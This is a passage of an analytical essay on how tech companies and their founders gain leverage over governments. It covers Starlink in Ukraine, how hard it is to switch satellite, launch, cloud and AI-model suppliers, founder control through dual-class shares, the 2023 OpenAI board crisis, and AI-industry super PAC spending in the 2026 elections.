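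SpaceX depends on the government too. Federal agencies provided about $3.9 billion of its $18.7 billion revenue in 2025, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *One Number From SpaceX’s Pre-IPO Disclosures Reveals Just How Fragile This Business* (2026). That was 20.9% of revenue, down from 25.2% two years earlier, and the agencies can end their contracts without notice. SpaceX warns in its prospectus, the *S-1/A*, that it also needs launch licences from the Federal Aviation Administration and radio spectrum from the Federal Communications Commission. Its satellites wear out, so if it could not launch replacements, Starlink would gradually deteriorate.

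In principle, the government could pressure a company more effectively through licences than through contracts. If regulators held up Starlink launches but let SpaceX keep launching military satellites, the government would lose much less than if it cancelled its own orders. However, regulators would need a lawful reason, and a court could block open retaliation, as Judge Lin did in part of the Anthropic case. The government can also withhold future work, which is easier than ending a contract for something the military already uses. The Pentagon, for example, considered giving SpaceX a smaller role in a planned missile defence system.

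In Emerson's terms, this relation is roughly balanced. The government's dependence on SpaceX protected the company's contracts from Trump, but it did not give Musk influence over everything else the government did. The bill he had attacked became law a month after their quarrel.

### When Musk and Washington agree

| Case | Did the company and its government disagree? | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
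| Kherson, 2022 | Apparently, if both Reuters reports are right | Private power |
| Crimea, 2022 | Unclear, because no presidential order came | Private power that the government could perhaps have overruled |
| Khan's email, 2025 | The sanctions left Microsoft little choice | State power |
| Minerals talks, 2025 | Unknown; Musk denied there was a threat | State power, if the report is right |
| Starlink licences, 2025 | No | A bargain that served both |
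| Trump and Musk, 2025 | Yes, openly | Mutual dependence |

The home-government explanation works best where Washington can give a legal order. It works less well for Starlink in wartime, when presidents have mostly made requests instead. The reported Starlink cutoff in Kherson is the best evidence that a founder can act against his government's policy, but the report relies on unnamed sources, and Musk may never have received a direct order to restore service.

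In the licensing campaign, SpaceX gained customers and Washington got an American network established ahead of its Chinese and Russian rivals. The other countries took most of the risk. A large multinational complained that Lesotho had exempted Starlink from requirements its competitors still had to meet. In Gambia, where telecoms provide at least 20% of tax revenue, critics feared that Starlink would drive out local companies and then raise its prices. Starlink might also give Gambians faster and more reliable internet, but if they came to depend on it, both SpaceX and the US government would gain leverage over Gambia.

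The Starshield limits of late 2026 may also have suited both Musk and someone in the White House, though nobody has shown that they had an agreement. A country in Ukraine's position can ask the president to overrule Musk, or hope that Musk will resist the president. Neither option helps when the two men want the same thing, and after June 2025 both knew how much an open fight could hurt them.

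## How hard it is to replace a supplier: satellites, rockets, cloud computing and AI models

Ukraine could also try to buy from another supplier. Shares in Eutelsat, the French company that owns the rival OneWeb satellite network, jumped after the October limits. *Ukraine's Starlink woes spur Europe to look for non-Musk alternatives* (Novelly and Demarest, 2026) describes competitors pitching their services more urgently. Six weeks later, though, Ukraine's interceptors were still using Starshield and losing their connection.

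Replacing a supplier takes two steps. Somebody has to build an alternative, and the customer then has to move to it.

Building a replacement is hardest where a company must spend most of the money before it can serve anyone. A satellite in low orbit passes out of view within minutes, so a company needs a large fleet to give even one country an unbroken connection. Once the fleet is up, serving another country costs little more because the satellites already pass over it. SpaceX announced this summer that it had 12 million customers, so it can spread its costs over far more people than a new competitor can.

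Switching to the alternative can also be slow. Users need new equipment and training. If engineers have designed a drone around one company's antenna, or a tax office has written its software for one company's cloud, they have to redo that work. Military suppliers also need security approvals, which took 18 months in Anthropic's case.

### Satellites

SpaceX has more than 11,000 satellites and OneWeb has just over 600, according to figures Novelly and Demarest cite from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Drawing on SpaceX's disclosures, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Starlink Now Reaches More People Than Live in China and India Combined* (2026) reports that the company's fleet is roughly 75% of all active manoeuvrable satellites. In 2025 alone, SpaceX launched 3,180 satellites (Forrester, *SpaceX*, 2026), about five times as many as OneWeb has in total.

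Comparing satellite counts makes OneWeb's disadvantage in coverage look larger than it is. Its satellites orbit at about 1,200 km, more than twice as high as many of SpaceX's, so each one can reach more of the Earth's surface and the network needs fewer of them.

The terminals are the bigger problem for Ukraine. Averre (2026) reports in *How Ukraine is using SpaceX to escape Elon Musk* that OneWeb's terminals are heavy and cost as much as $10,000, and that even the portable military version Eutelsat introduced in February weighs about 9 kg. Owen (2026) points out in *The billionaires who can switch off a war* that Starlink terminals do not work with OneWeb, so Ukraine would have to replace thousands of them at the front. Owen adds that OneWeb has had trouble with capacity and performance.

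Eutelsat's chief executive, Jean-François Fallacher, said in October that its service was already available in Ukraine and could be used for drones. He may have meant large ones, since a 9 kg terminal is far too heavy for a small interceptor. Within months, OneWeb could probably handle some communications for headquarters, hospitals and government offices, but it could not replace Starshield in the air.

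By early October, Amazon had built 1,000 satellites for its Amazon Leo network, but only 396 of a planned 3,232 were in orbit, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Amazon built 1000 satellites. Only 396 are in orbit* (2026). *Arianespace Mission Takes Amazon Leo to More than 400 Satellites* (Jewett, 2026) reports that a launch on 24 November took the total past 400. Amazon still has about 2,800 left to launch, fewer than SpaceX launched last year. Amazon Leo would give Ukraine a second supplier with a different owner, but Washington could put pressure on Amazon just as it can on SpaceX.

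The European Union's planned network, IRIS², would avoid that problem. The EU signed the main contract in December 2024. The European Space Agency's *IRIS² reinforced and accelerated as implementation advances* (2026) describes a plan for 348 satellites, with the first launches by 2029. The agency expects services to begin in stages from that year, while Owen gives 2030. Tom's Hardware's *Europe expands its Starlink rival to 348 satellites* puts the cost at €15.6 billion. Only the governments of EU members, Norway and Iceland will have access, so Ukraine would need to join the programme or get special permission.

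Ukraine is also trying to build its own network. The Ukrainian company HIMERA and Denmark's GomSpace have tested a first satellite, launched on 1 October. The full network would need at least 100 satellites and take one to two years in good conditions, according to the chief executive quoted by Vivdych (2026) in *At least 100 satellites, fast but maybe not as fast as Starlink*. But the wait for a SpaceX launch is at least 22 months unless the customer makes special arrangements, and ground terminals are scarce. Two Finnish companies, ICEYE and Nokia, are exploring a separate network with Ukraine's defence ministry and expect to launch their first satellites in 2028.

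For small, fast drones, Ukraine probably has no replacement for Starshield before 2028. Russia is in a similar position. It lost Starlink in February, and its own new network, Rassvet, has just over 30 satellites.

Even the Pentagon has trouble replacing a satellite supplier during a war. SpaceX reportedly raised its prices for military satellite services during this year's operations against Iran. Lunić writes that the Pentagon paid because it could not realistically replace the service mid-campaign. He warns that a backup supplier listed in a contract is of little use unless it can take over a mission during a conflict. An army can test this only by practising with the backup, which means buying terminals and airtime it may never need in a war.

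### Rockets

Several companies trying to compete with Starlink depend on SpaceX to reach orbit. On 7 December SpaceX launched the first 32 satellites in a programme to renew OneWeb's ageing network. The launch was the 128th flight of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket in 2026 (Wall, 2026, *SpaceX launches 32 internet satellites to orbit*). SpaceX also launched HIMERA's test satellite, and Amazon has bought launches from it.

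Amazon's experience shows how little spare capacity rocket companies other than SpaceX have. Before December, Amazon had booked just over 100 launches, spread over several companies and several years. SpaceX's Falcon 9 flies more often than that in one year. Keith (2026) reports in *Amazon Leo to Launch 40 More Broadband Satellites Nov. 13* that Vulcan, one of the rockets Amazon relies on, was grounded for months in 2026. Amazon's finished satellites piled up in Florida.

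Amazon (2026) announced on 3 December that it had bought another 120 launches from Blue Origin, the rocket company that Jeff Bezos also founded. The launches will carry more than 5,000 satellites, but the first is not due until 2029. Even with its money, Amazon has to wait that long for new capacity, so a European government probably could not get it much sooner. Europe's own rockets, Ariane 6 and Vega C, fly far less often than Falcon 9 and cost more.

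A launch company can refuse a customer's next launch, but unlike a network operator, it cannot cut off service from satellites it has already delivered to orbit. If it refuses, the customer's service continues but gradually deteriorates as the satellites wear out.

In March 2022 Russia refused to launch a batch of OneWeb's satellites unless the British government gave up its stake in the company. OneWeb turned to other launch companies, and SpaceX flew its first OneWeb mission nine months later, in December. OneWeb could switch that quickly because SpaceX had spare launch capacity. A company that wanted to leave SpaceX would find much less capacity elsewhere, and moving a whole constellation's launches would probably take years.

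SpaceX has good reasons to keep launching its rivals' satellites, since it earns money from the launches and refusing could lead to an antitrust case. But it can still affect a rival's progress through its prices and launch schedule. If a Ukrainian network had to wait 22 months for rockets, Ukraine would depend on Starshield throughout that time.

### Cloud computing

Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 67% of the world's business spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*. Their combined share has been growing slowly. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) shows it rising from 61% to 63% in the two years to autumn 2025.

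New companies can still enter the market, especially where demand is new. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, went from almost nothing to more than $1.5 billion in quarterly cloud revenue within two years, according to TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*. That was only a little over 1% of the market.

A government's dependence on its cloud provider has more to do with how it uses the cloud than with market shares. Stored files are easy to move. Israel's Unit 8200 reportedly moved its phone recordings off Microsoft's cloud within days. Software is harder to move because programmers often build it around one provider's databases, login systems and security tools. They have to rewrite and test each of these programs before it can run anywhere else. Moving hundreds of them would probably take a ministry years.

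The International Criminal Court's move to new office software falls between these cases in difficulty. The court confirmed the move almost nine months after the sanctions on its prosecutor.

Cloud companies now offer European governments a "sovereign cloud", a loose term for services that promise more local control. The protection depends on who owns and runs the machines:

| Arrangement | Could a US order expose the data? | Could a US order stop the service? |
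|---|---|---|
| An American company runs data centres in Europe with European staff | Yes, if the company can read the data | Yes, at once |
| A European company runs American software on its own machines | Less easily | Not at once, but updates and support could end |
| A European company runs its own or open-source software | Only if the company has American ties | Not directly, though it may still need American chips |

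Storing data outside the United States protects buyers less than they may expect. Under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, American authorities can require a company under US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored abroad. A customer can protect its files by encrypting them and keeping the keys itself, but encryption doesn't stop a provider from cutting off service. A customer under US sanctions could lose access to a server in Frankfurt as easily as to one in Virginia.

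Under the second arrangement, a government is in much the same position as the Pentagon with its copies of Claude, except that a lack of security updates becomes dangerous much sooner than a lack of features.

AI adds to the problem because it needs very large numbers of specialised chips. The largest AI data centre operating in September 2026 was SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, with an estimated 946 megawatts of power for its computers, according to the research group Epoch AI. A government does not need a data centre that large to use an existing model, but training a competitive one would take far more computing power than using one, and few organisations outside the big technology companies have that much.

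### AI models

Governments have more choice of AI models. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, counts four substantial providers of closed models, which customers normally use through the developer's own service or a cloud company. Many other developers publish open-weight models. Anyone can download the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and run the model, and the developer cannot switch off a downloaded copy.

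Open-weight models are not quite as good as closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the gap as the time since a public closed model first scored as high as the open model on a combined index of AI tests. On 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Kimi came out in November, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model.

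The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. That gap matters to governments that refuse to use Chinese models. China cannot disable a copy of Kimi that runs on another country's computers, but a security agency may still worry that the model has hidden flaws or biases.

Three months is at the optimistic end of estimates of how far open models lag. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. Barry found a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). *How far behind are open models?* compares scores on 17 tests and finds a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can tune their models to tests they can see. A government's own work is more like a private test, so open models may perform worse on it than the headline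 figures suggest.

The gap between open and closed models matters more for some jobs than for others. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) concludes that both kinds can handle tasks that would take a person less than eight hours, but only closed models can handle tasks of eight to twelve hours. An agency that summarises documents would lose little by switching to an open model, while one that searches for flaws in an enemy's software could lose a great deal, because the enemy may be using the better model.

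These figures measure how much worse the replacement would be, not how long a switch takes. A government can often install the replacement the same day. Most models take in text and produce text, so a program that uses one can usually use another after small changes. Unlike a switch between satellite networks, this requires no new antennas, and the developer can serve a new customer without launching anything.

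A government that runs its own copy of a model can also keep it working while testing a new one, an advantage that no Starlink user has. The Pentagon's copies of Claude kept running during the roughly six months it took to move most of its classified work to other models. By contrast, when SpaceX limits Starshield, Ukraine has to look for a replacement while its drones are already losing their connection.

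Several things could make future switches slower:

- *Tailored workflows.* Staff learn which instructions work with a particular model, and programmers connect it to databases and other tools. As agencies let AI carry out longer tasks on its own, they will have to retest more of this work with each new model, because two models with the same average score can fail in different places.
- *Classified deployment.* A replacement needs security approval and a way onto the classified network, however good it is. The Pentagon now has several approved suppliers, so its next switch could be faster.
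- *Shortage of computing power.* A rival developer may have a good enough model but too few spare chips to run it for a large new customer. Open-weight models need chips as well. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion weights, so it takes up more than a terabyte of memory even at one byte each, and a government would need many copies to serve a whole department.

The shortage of chips also connects the market for AI models to the market for cloud computing. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out much of the computing power that other organisations use to run AI. If a ministry replaces a closed model with an open one on the same cloud, it no longer depends on the closed model's developer, but the cloud company can still cut it off.

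### Where leverage is strongest

The switching times in this table are rough estimates based on the cases above.

| Layer | Suppliers | Time to switch | Can the supplier cut service remotely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite internet | SpaceX, with OneWeb far behind and Amazon Leo just starting | Months for offices and headquarters; probably 2028 or later for small drones | Yes, at once |
| Rockets | SpaceX, plus several companies with much less capacity | Nine months at best; years for a whole constellation | No, but it can refuse the next launch |
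| Cloud computing | Three large companies and many smaller ones | Days for stored files; probably years for complex systems | Yes, unless the customer or a local company runs the machines |
| AI models | About four leading closed developers, plus many open-weight ones | Minutes to install; about six months for most of the Pentagon's classified work | Yes on the developer's own service; no for a copy the customer runs |

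Suppliers have the most leverage in satellite internet, especially over an army that uses it on moving drones. SpaceX can cut the service in seconds, and the customer may need years to replace it. A cloud company could do even more damage to a government that keeps all its systems in one place, but the government can prepare by keeping copies elsewhere, whereas it cannot keep a spare satellite network.

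Of the four kinds of supplier, AI developers have the least leverage at present, as long as their customers keep a second model ready and have the chips to run it. SpaceX is harder to replace because it leads in both satellites and rockets. Ukraine's plan for its own satellite network, for example, depends partly on how soon SpaceX agrees to launch it.

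## Why one founder can decide for a whole company

Ukraine depends on SpaceX because no other company can yet connect the country's small, fast drones. This gives SpaceX leverage over the government, and Musk can decide how to use it. How freely a founder can use his company's leverage depends on whether anyone inside the company can refuse him, overrule him or remove him.

Microsoft's leverage over governments, by comparison, belongs to the company much more than to any one person. Many governments would struggle to work without its software, but each of its shares carries one vote, no shareholder controls it, and its board can dismiss the chief executive, Satya Nadella.

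Any chief executive can give an order in minutes, while a board may not meet for weeks, so voting rights rarely stop a decision in advance. But an executive who could be voted out over a decision has a reason to consult others first.

### Shares with unequal votes

If every share carries one vote, founders who sell most of their company eventually lose control of it. Many technology companies avoid this by issuing two classes of shares. The public buys shares with one vote each, and the founders keep shares with ten votes or more.

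Suppose a founder owns a fraction *s* of all the shares, each of the founder's shares carries *k* votes, and everyone else's shares carry one vote:

- founder's fraction of the votes = *ks* ÷ (*ks* + 1 − *s*)

In a company with 1,000 shares, a founder might hold 100 shares with ten votes each, while everyone else holds 900 shares with one vote each. The founder would own 10% of the company but have 1,000 of the 1,900 votes, or about 53%.

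Suppose a founder owns a fraction *s* of a company in shares with *k* votes each, and all other shares have one vote. The founder loses the majority when *s* falls to 1 ÷ (*k* + 1), because the founder's votes then only equal everyone else's (*ks* = 1 − *s*). With ten-vote shares, that is one eleventh of the company, or about 9.1%. With twenty-vote shares, it is about 4.8%.

A founder can fall to that level in two ways. The company may issue new shares to raise money. In the example, another 100 one-vote shares would leave the founder with exactly half the votes. The founder may also sell shares, and ten-vote shares usually become one-vote shares when an outsider buys them. If the founder instead sold ten shares, everyone else would have 910 votes to the founder's 900. Alphabet can avoid the first problem by issuing shares with no votes.

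Meta fits the formula closely. Meta (2026) reported that 342 million ten-vote shares and 1,758 million one-vote shares were represented at its annual meeting in May. The ten-vote shares made up 16% of the shares at the meeting but carried 66% of the votes. Zuckerberg owns nearly all the ten-vote shares. He has 61% of Meta's votes but owns roughly 13% of the company, according to *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a shareholder proposal on the website of the investor network PRI.

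Musk owns almost half of SpaceX but has about 82% of the votes, because he holds shares that carry ten votes each. He would have about 90% if all his shares carried ten votes and nobody else's did, but some of his carry only one, and a few other people also hold ten-vote shares.

According to the prospectus, the ten-vote shareholders, voting as a separate group, elect 51% of the directors while any ten-vote share exists. Musk can therefore choose most of the board as long as he holds most of the ten-vote shares, even if those shares become a small part of the company.

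Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic's seven founders instead own a company that holds a single share, called Class F, with 50.1% of the votes on almost every shareholder decision. Judging by the share counts he gives, the founders together own roughly 10% of Anthropic, and each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. With ten-vote shares, those donations would leave them with about 2% of the company and 17% of the votes. The Class F share keeps them at 50.1% no matter how much they give away or how many new shares Anthropic issues.

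Unequal voting rights have become more common. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 41% of companies listing in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with an average of about 10% over the previous 45 years.

### Who can remove the chief executive

| Company | Who has the most votes | Who can remove the chief executive | What stands in the way |
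|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Musk, about 82% | Only the ten-vote shareholders | Musk owns most of the ten-vote shares |
| Meta | Zuckerberg, 61% | The board | Zuckerberg can replace the directors |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, 52.7% together | The board | Little, if the two founders agree |
| OpenAI | A nonprofit, on who sits on the board | The board | Staff and investors may side with the chief executive |
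| Anthropic | Seven founders jointly, 50.1% on most matters | The board, most of which a trust elects | The founders and staff may be able to overrule the trust |

Even when a founder controls the votes, the board usually keeps the formal right to dismiss the chief executive, according to the Deccan Chronicle. Zuckerberg could replace directors who tried to dismiss him, but their objection would at least be public. SpaceX's board has no right to dismiss Elon Musk, a provision that Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk called "not common" in the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*.

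Shareholders who think Musk is harming SpaceX will also find it hard to take him to court. To sue its directors on the company's behalf, they must together own 3% of the shares, a stake SpaceX valued at about $53 billion. They cannot bring a class action, and they give up the right to a jury trial.

The rule on shareholder proposals is even stricter. Anyone making a proposal must have held 3% of the voting shares for six months and must solicit the holders of at least 67% of the votes. Shareholders other than Musk have less than 18% of the votes combined, so nobody can meet that condition without asking him.

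In May, CalPERS, California's pension fund for public employees, and the comptrollers of New York State and New York City objected to these terms in a letter described in The Texas Lawbook. They also complained that Musk holds three of SpaceX's top jobs while running several other companies. They relied on media reports, but the filing SpaceX published a week later contained every provision they criticised (Fortune, 2026).

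Alphabet's two founders control the company only if they vote together, and neither runs it. Together they could replace its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Outside shareholders still have little say. All ten proposals they put to the annual meeting in June 2026 failed.

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The conditions of that change appear in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Only the nonprofit can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The nonprofit's safety committee can halt the release of a model, and the company's directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests on safety and security issues. Microsoft received a 27% stake, according to Virginia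 Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025), but the stake does not let it choose the board.

The same people sit on the boards of OpenAI's nonprofit and its company, except for Zico Kolter, the safety committee chair, who sits only on the nonprofit's board, according to a September review by Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring. To replace the company's board, the nonprofit's directors would mostly have to dismiss themselves. OpenAI had promised that by late October it would add a second director who sat only on the nonprofit's board, and it had not done so when the review came out.

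Kolter testified in a lawsuit between Musk and Altman that the safety committee had formally requested delays to models twice, and that nobody had resisted. But the committee's members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no sign that they have any staff of their own. Not For Private Gain has also asked OpenAI whether the committee reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon, which gave the military access to OpenAI's models for classified work. If it did not, the only body that can overrule management on safety had no part in the decision to grant that access.

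Anthropic's board answers mainly to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. A separate class of shares lets the trust elect most of the directors. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the trustees cannot run the company or set its strategy, so they influence decisions about Claude mostly through the directors they choose.

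*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a plan for the trust to elect one of Anthropic's five directors at first, then two, then three. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that the trust's appointees had become a majority of the board. When Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms about two months earlier, the trust had not yet chosen most of the directors, who could have dismissed him.

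Amodei needs at least three of the other six founders to agree before he can direct the votes of the founders' share. If no majority of the founders agrees, the share's votes follow the public shareholders'. But the founders have worked together for years. The trust's position may also be less secure than it looks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. He expects the trust to run Anthropic only once enough founders have left.

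### How OpenAI's board lost to Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors voted to dismiss Altman. The board said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. It had the legal right to remove him because it was the board of the nonprofit that controlled the company, and Altman had no special shares with which to outvote it. He returned as chief executive five days later.

Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on its board. Within three days of Altman's dismissal, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that the company would hire Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman to lead a new research group. Microsoft also promised jobs to any OpenAI employees who followed them, and more than 700 of the roughly 770 signed a letter threatening to do so unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted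 to dismiss Altman, signed it too.

The directors could remove Altman, but they could not make anyone work for his replacement. In Emerson's terms, OpenAI depended on its researchers and on Microsoft's money and computers, and the researchers now had an equally good alternative. If the board had held out, it might have kept legal control of a company with almost no staff. Three of the four directors who had dismissed Altman left the board.

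Loyalty was probably not the employees' only motive. They were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put that sale in doubt. The directors also weakened their own position by giving almost no explanation for the dismissal, surprising Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and having no permanent successor ready. They might have won if they had published their evidence and prepared Microsoft in advance.

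Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's nonprofit could face the same problem today. Their directors can dismiss a chief executive, but employees who own valuable shares may see the dismissal as a threat to their savings, and rival developers would be eager to hire them. SpaceX would be less vulnerable if Musk left and took his engineers with him, because its satellites would stay in orbit, but nobody except Musk can dismiss him.

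### When employees refuse

Employees can also restrain the people who run a company. In 2018 thousands of Google's staff signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google said it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. Page and Brin controlled most of Google's votes throughout, but they still needed employees to write the software. The Pentagon continued the programme, and Palantir later took over much of the work.

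Employee pressure has become a weaker check on Google. In 2024 the company fired about 50 employees after protests against Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government. In 2025 it dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons, and in 2026 it agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified work, although some of its employees had backed Anthropic in court.

The job market explains part of the change. Large technology companies have laid off many workers since 2022, so refusing an assignment is riskier. An engineer who objects to military work also has fewer places to go, because most leading American AI developers now do such work. The strongest AI researchers are still hard to replace, so their employers have reason to listen to them. Engineers whose work an AI system could do have less bargaining power.

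Employees who refuse to work on a project have the most influence when it needs many people for a long time, as Maven did. Changing Starlink's coverage takes a few engineers and perhaps an hour. If Reuters' account of Kherson is right, one senior engineer passed on Musk's order and his colleagues carried it out. A few months earlier, SpaceX had fired several employees for organising an open letter that criticised Musk, which may have discouraged others from objecting.

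Employees also refused en masse during the OpenAI crisis, and their refusal protected the chief executive from his board. Employees can use their leverage to restrain a founder, but they do so only when they disagree with him.

### The case for founder control

Defenders of unequal votes say that founders can plan further ahead than investors, who may want a profit this quarter. Meta's management makes this argument against an equal-votes proposal summarised by Boardroom Alpha, and adds that independent directors already provide oversight. SpaceX is good evidence for the defenders, because its first three rockets failed and it spent years developing reusable boosters and a satellite network before either paid off.

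Ritter's figures also seem to support unequal voting rights. Since 1980, technology companies with unequal votes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years on the market, while those with equal votes have trailed by 2.4 points. But founders can usually insist on extra votes only when investors badly want the shares, so the companies with unequal votes may simply have been better to begin with. Three years is also a short period for testing an argument about long-term results.

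Founder control can also let a company keep to a principle even when that costs it money. Outside investors might have preferred Anthropic to give the Pentagon what it wanted rather than risk billions of dollars in revenue, but since the listing they have had no way to force the company to.

Critics reply that the same protection covers bad decisions. Zuckerberg spent more than $70 billion on virtual and augmented reality, and the many investors who objected could not stop him. A founder also keeps his votes if his judgement changes. The proposal at Meta would phase out the extra votes over about seven years, and Anthropic's founders lose their special share once fewer than three of them remain involved. SpaceX's ten-vote shares have no end date, and some transfers within a family keep the ten votes, so a government that trusts Musk today could later depend on an heir it knows nothing about.

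Both sides of this debate argue mostly about what is good for investors and overlook government customers. Equal votes at SpaceX would move power from Musk to fund managers without reducing the company's leverage over Ukraine. Fund managers might even want it to charge more, but they would probably be less willing to upset a large customer for reasons unrelated to profit. An independent board could also require written rules and a second signature before anyone cut off an army's service. Musk could adopt such rules himself, but he could also drop them at any time.

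## Campaign money, public office and reliance on AI investment

Musk's control of SpaceX lets him influence governments that need its satellites. Wealthy founders and investors can also influence policy without withholding a service, by funding election campaigns or taking government posts. Both are forms of instrumental power. The AI industry may also have structural power because the economy has come to rely on its investment.

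### Musk's election spending

Filings with the Federal Election Commission (FEC) show that Musk spent about $290 million on the 2024 US elections, more than any other known donor. Most of it went to America PAC, a super PAC he founded to help elect Trump. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates. They usually cannot coordinate their spending with candidates either, but in March 2024 the FEC allowed them to plan door-to-door canvassing with campaigns. America PAC then took on much of Trump's canvassing in the closest states.

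Musk said in June 2025 that Trump would have lost without him. Nobody can check this, because nobody knows how the states where his canvassers worked would have voted without them. His money doesn't guarantee a win. In April 2025 Musk and groups he funded spent more than $20 million on an election to Wisconsin's Supreme Court, and their candidate lost by ten points.

America PAC also did badly in the 2026 midterm elections. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard*, which compares FEC filings with results, finds that the committee spent $86.7 million on 42 general-election races with a declared winner. Only $640,000 of that, about 1%, went to supporting the winner or opposing the loser.

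The percentages on this scorecard mostly reflect which party each committee supported, because Democrats had a very good year. WinSenate, a committee that supports Democrats, put 100% of its $281.5 million behind winners, while its Republican counterpart put 3% of its money behind them. The scorecard therefore doesn't show that Musk's money had become less effective. For the same reason, Trump's victory in 2024 made America PAC look more powerful than anyone could show it was.

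### The AI industry's committees

Two networks of super PACs spend money to influence AI policy. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, favors light regulation and a single national set of rules that overrides state laws. Public First, which started a few months later to oppose it, favors stronger safeguards. Each network has one committee that supports Democrats and another that supports Republicans.

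In its official filing for 2025, Leading the Future (2026) reported receiving $50.3 million and having $39.3 million left at the end of December. Almost all the money received came from four people who, according to NOTUS, gave $12.5 million each: the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. Andreessen and Horowitz each gave another $12.5 million in February 2026.

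The money behind Public First is harder to trace, because its parent, Public First Action, is a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. Public First Action is tied to three super PACs, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had given the nonprofit $40 million, on the condition that none of it go towards influencing elections. The condition restricts less than it seems to, because if Anthropic pays for the group's public education work, the group can spend more of its other donors' money on elections.

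Six Anthropic employees have also given about $3.2 million directly to the super PACs, including $1 million from Amodei, according to filings collected in Citation Needed's *Public First*. The page also notes that critics think Anthropic is pushing for rules that would help its business.

The networks say they have raised more than their filings show. Leading the Future said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), but the filings in Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* add up to $80.8 million. The difference is probably pledges and gifts to Build American AI, an affiliated nonprofit that can keep its donors secret. Public First Action says it has raised $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

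| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main known donors | Andreessen, Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic (to the nonprofit) and its employees |
| Money raised, by its own account | More than $140 million by April 2026 | More than $80 million by June 2026 |
| Spending on federal races, from filings | $37.6 million in 50 races | $23.3 million in 14 races, before the general election |
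| Largest single effort | $8.2 million against Alex Bores | $13.2 million for Alex Bores |

In *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, White (2026) calculates from filings up to election day that all AI super PACs spent a combined $79 million on 68 seats in Congress. About $50 million of that helped Democrats and $29 million helped Republicans. The industry also spent money on state elections, where Meta set up its own committees.

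### New York's 12th district

Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of the most capable AI models. When he ran for Congress in Manhattan, Leading the Future spent more than $8 million to stop him in the Democratic primary of June 2026. Groups that favour regulation spent $19 million supporting him, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026).

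Bores finished second, so Leading the Future had beaten its main target despite being outspent by more than two to one. The result is weak evidence of its power, because observers had expected the winner, Micah Lasher, to beat Bores anyway, and Lasher had $10 million of support from Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor. Lasher then promised to pursue much the same AI regulation as Bores, and told the AI companies on election night that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you".

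Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. Anyone watching this race could have concluded that a legislator who regulates AI without the industry's agreement will face well-funded opposition, which was Leading the Future's intended message, or that such a legislator will have wealthy supporters, which was Public First's.

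After the primaries, the networks mostly avoided close contests. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future's largest general-election expenditure, about $5 million, supported Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that she lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline".

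The committees that want more regulation had mixed results too. Public First helped defeat a Republican congressman in Colorado, but in Alabama it spent $960,000 on a primary candidate who won the nomination and then lost the election. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Why winning proves little

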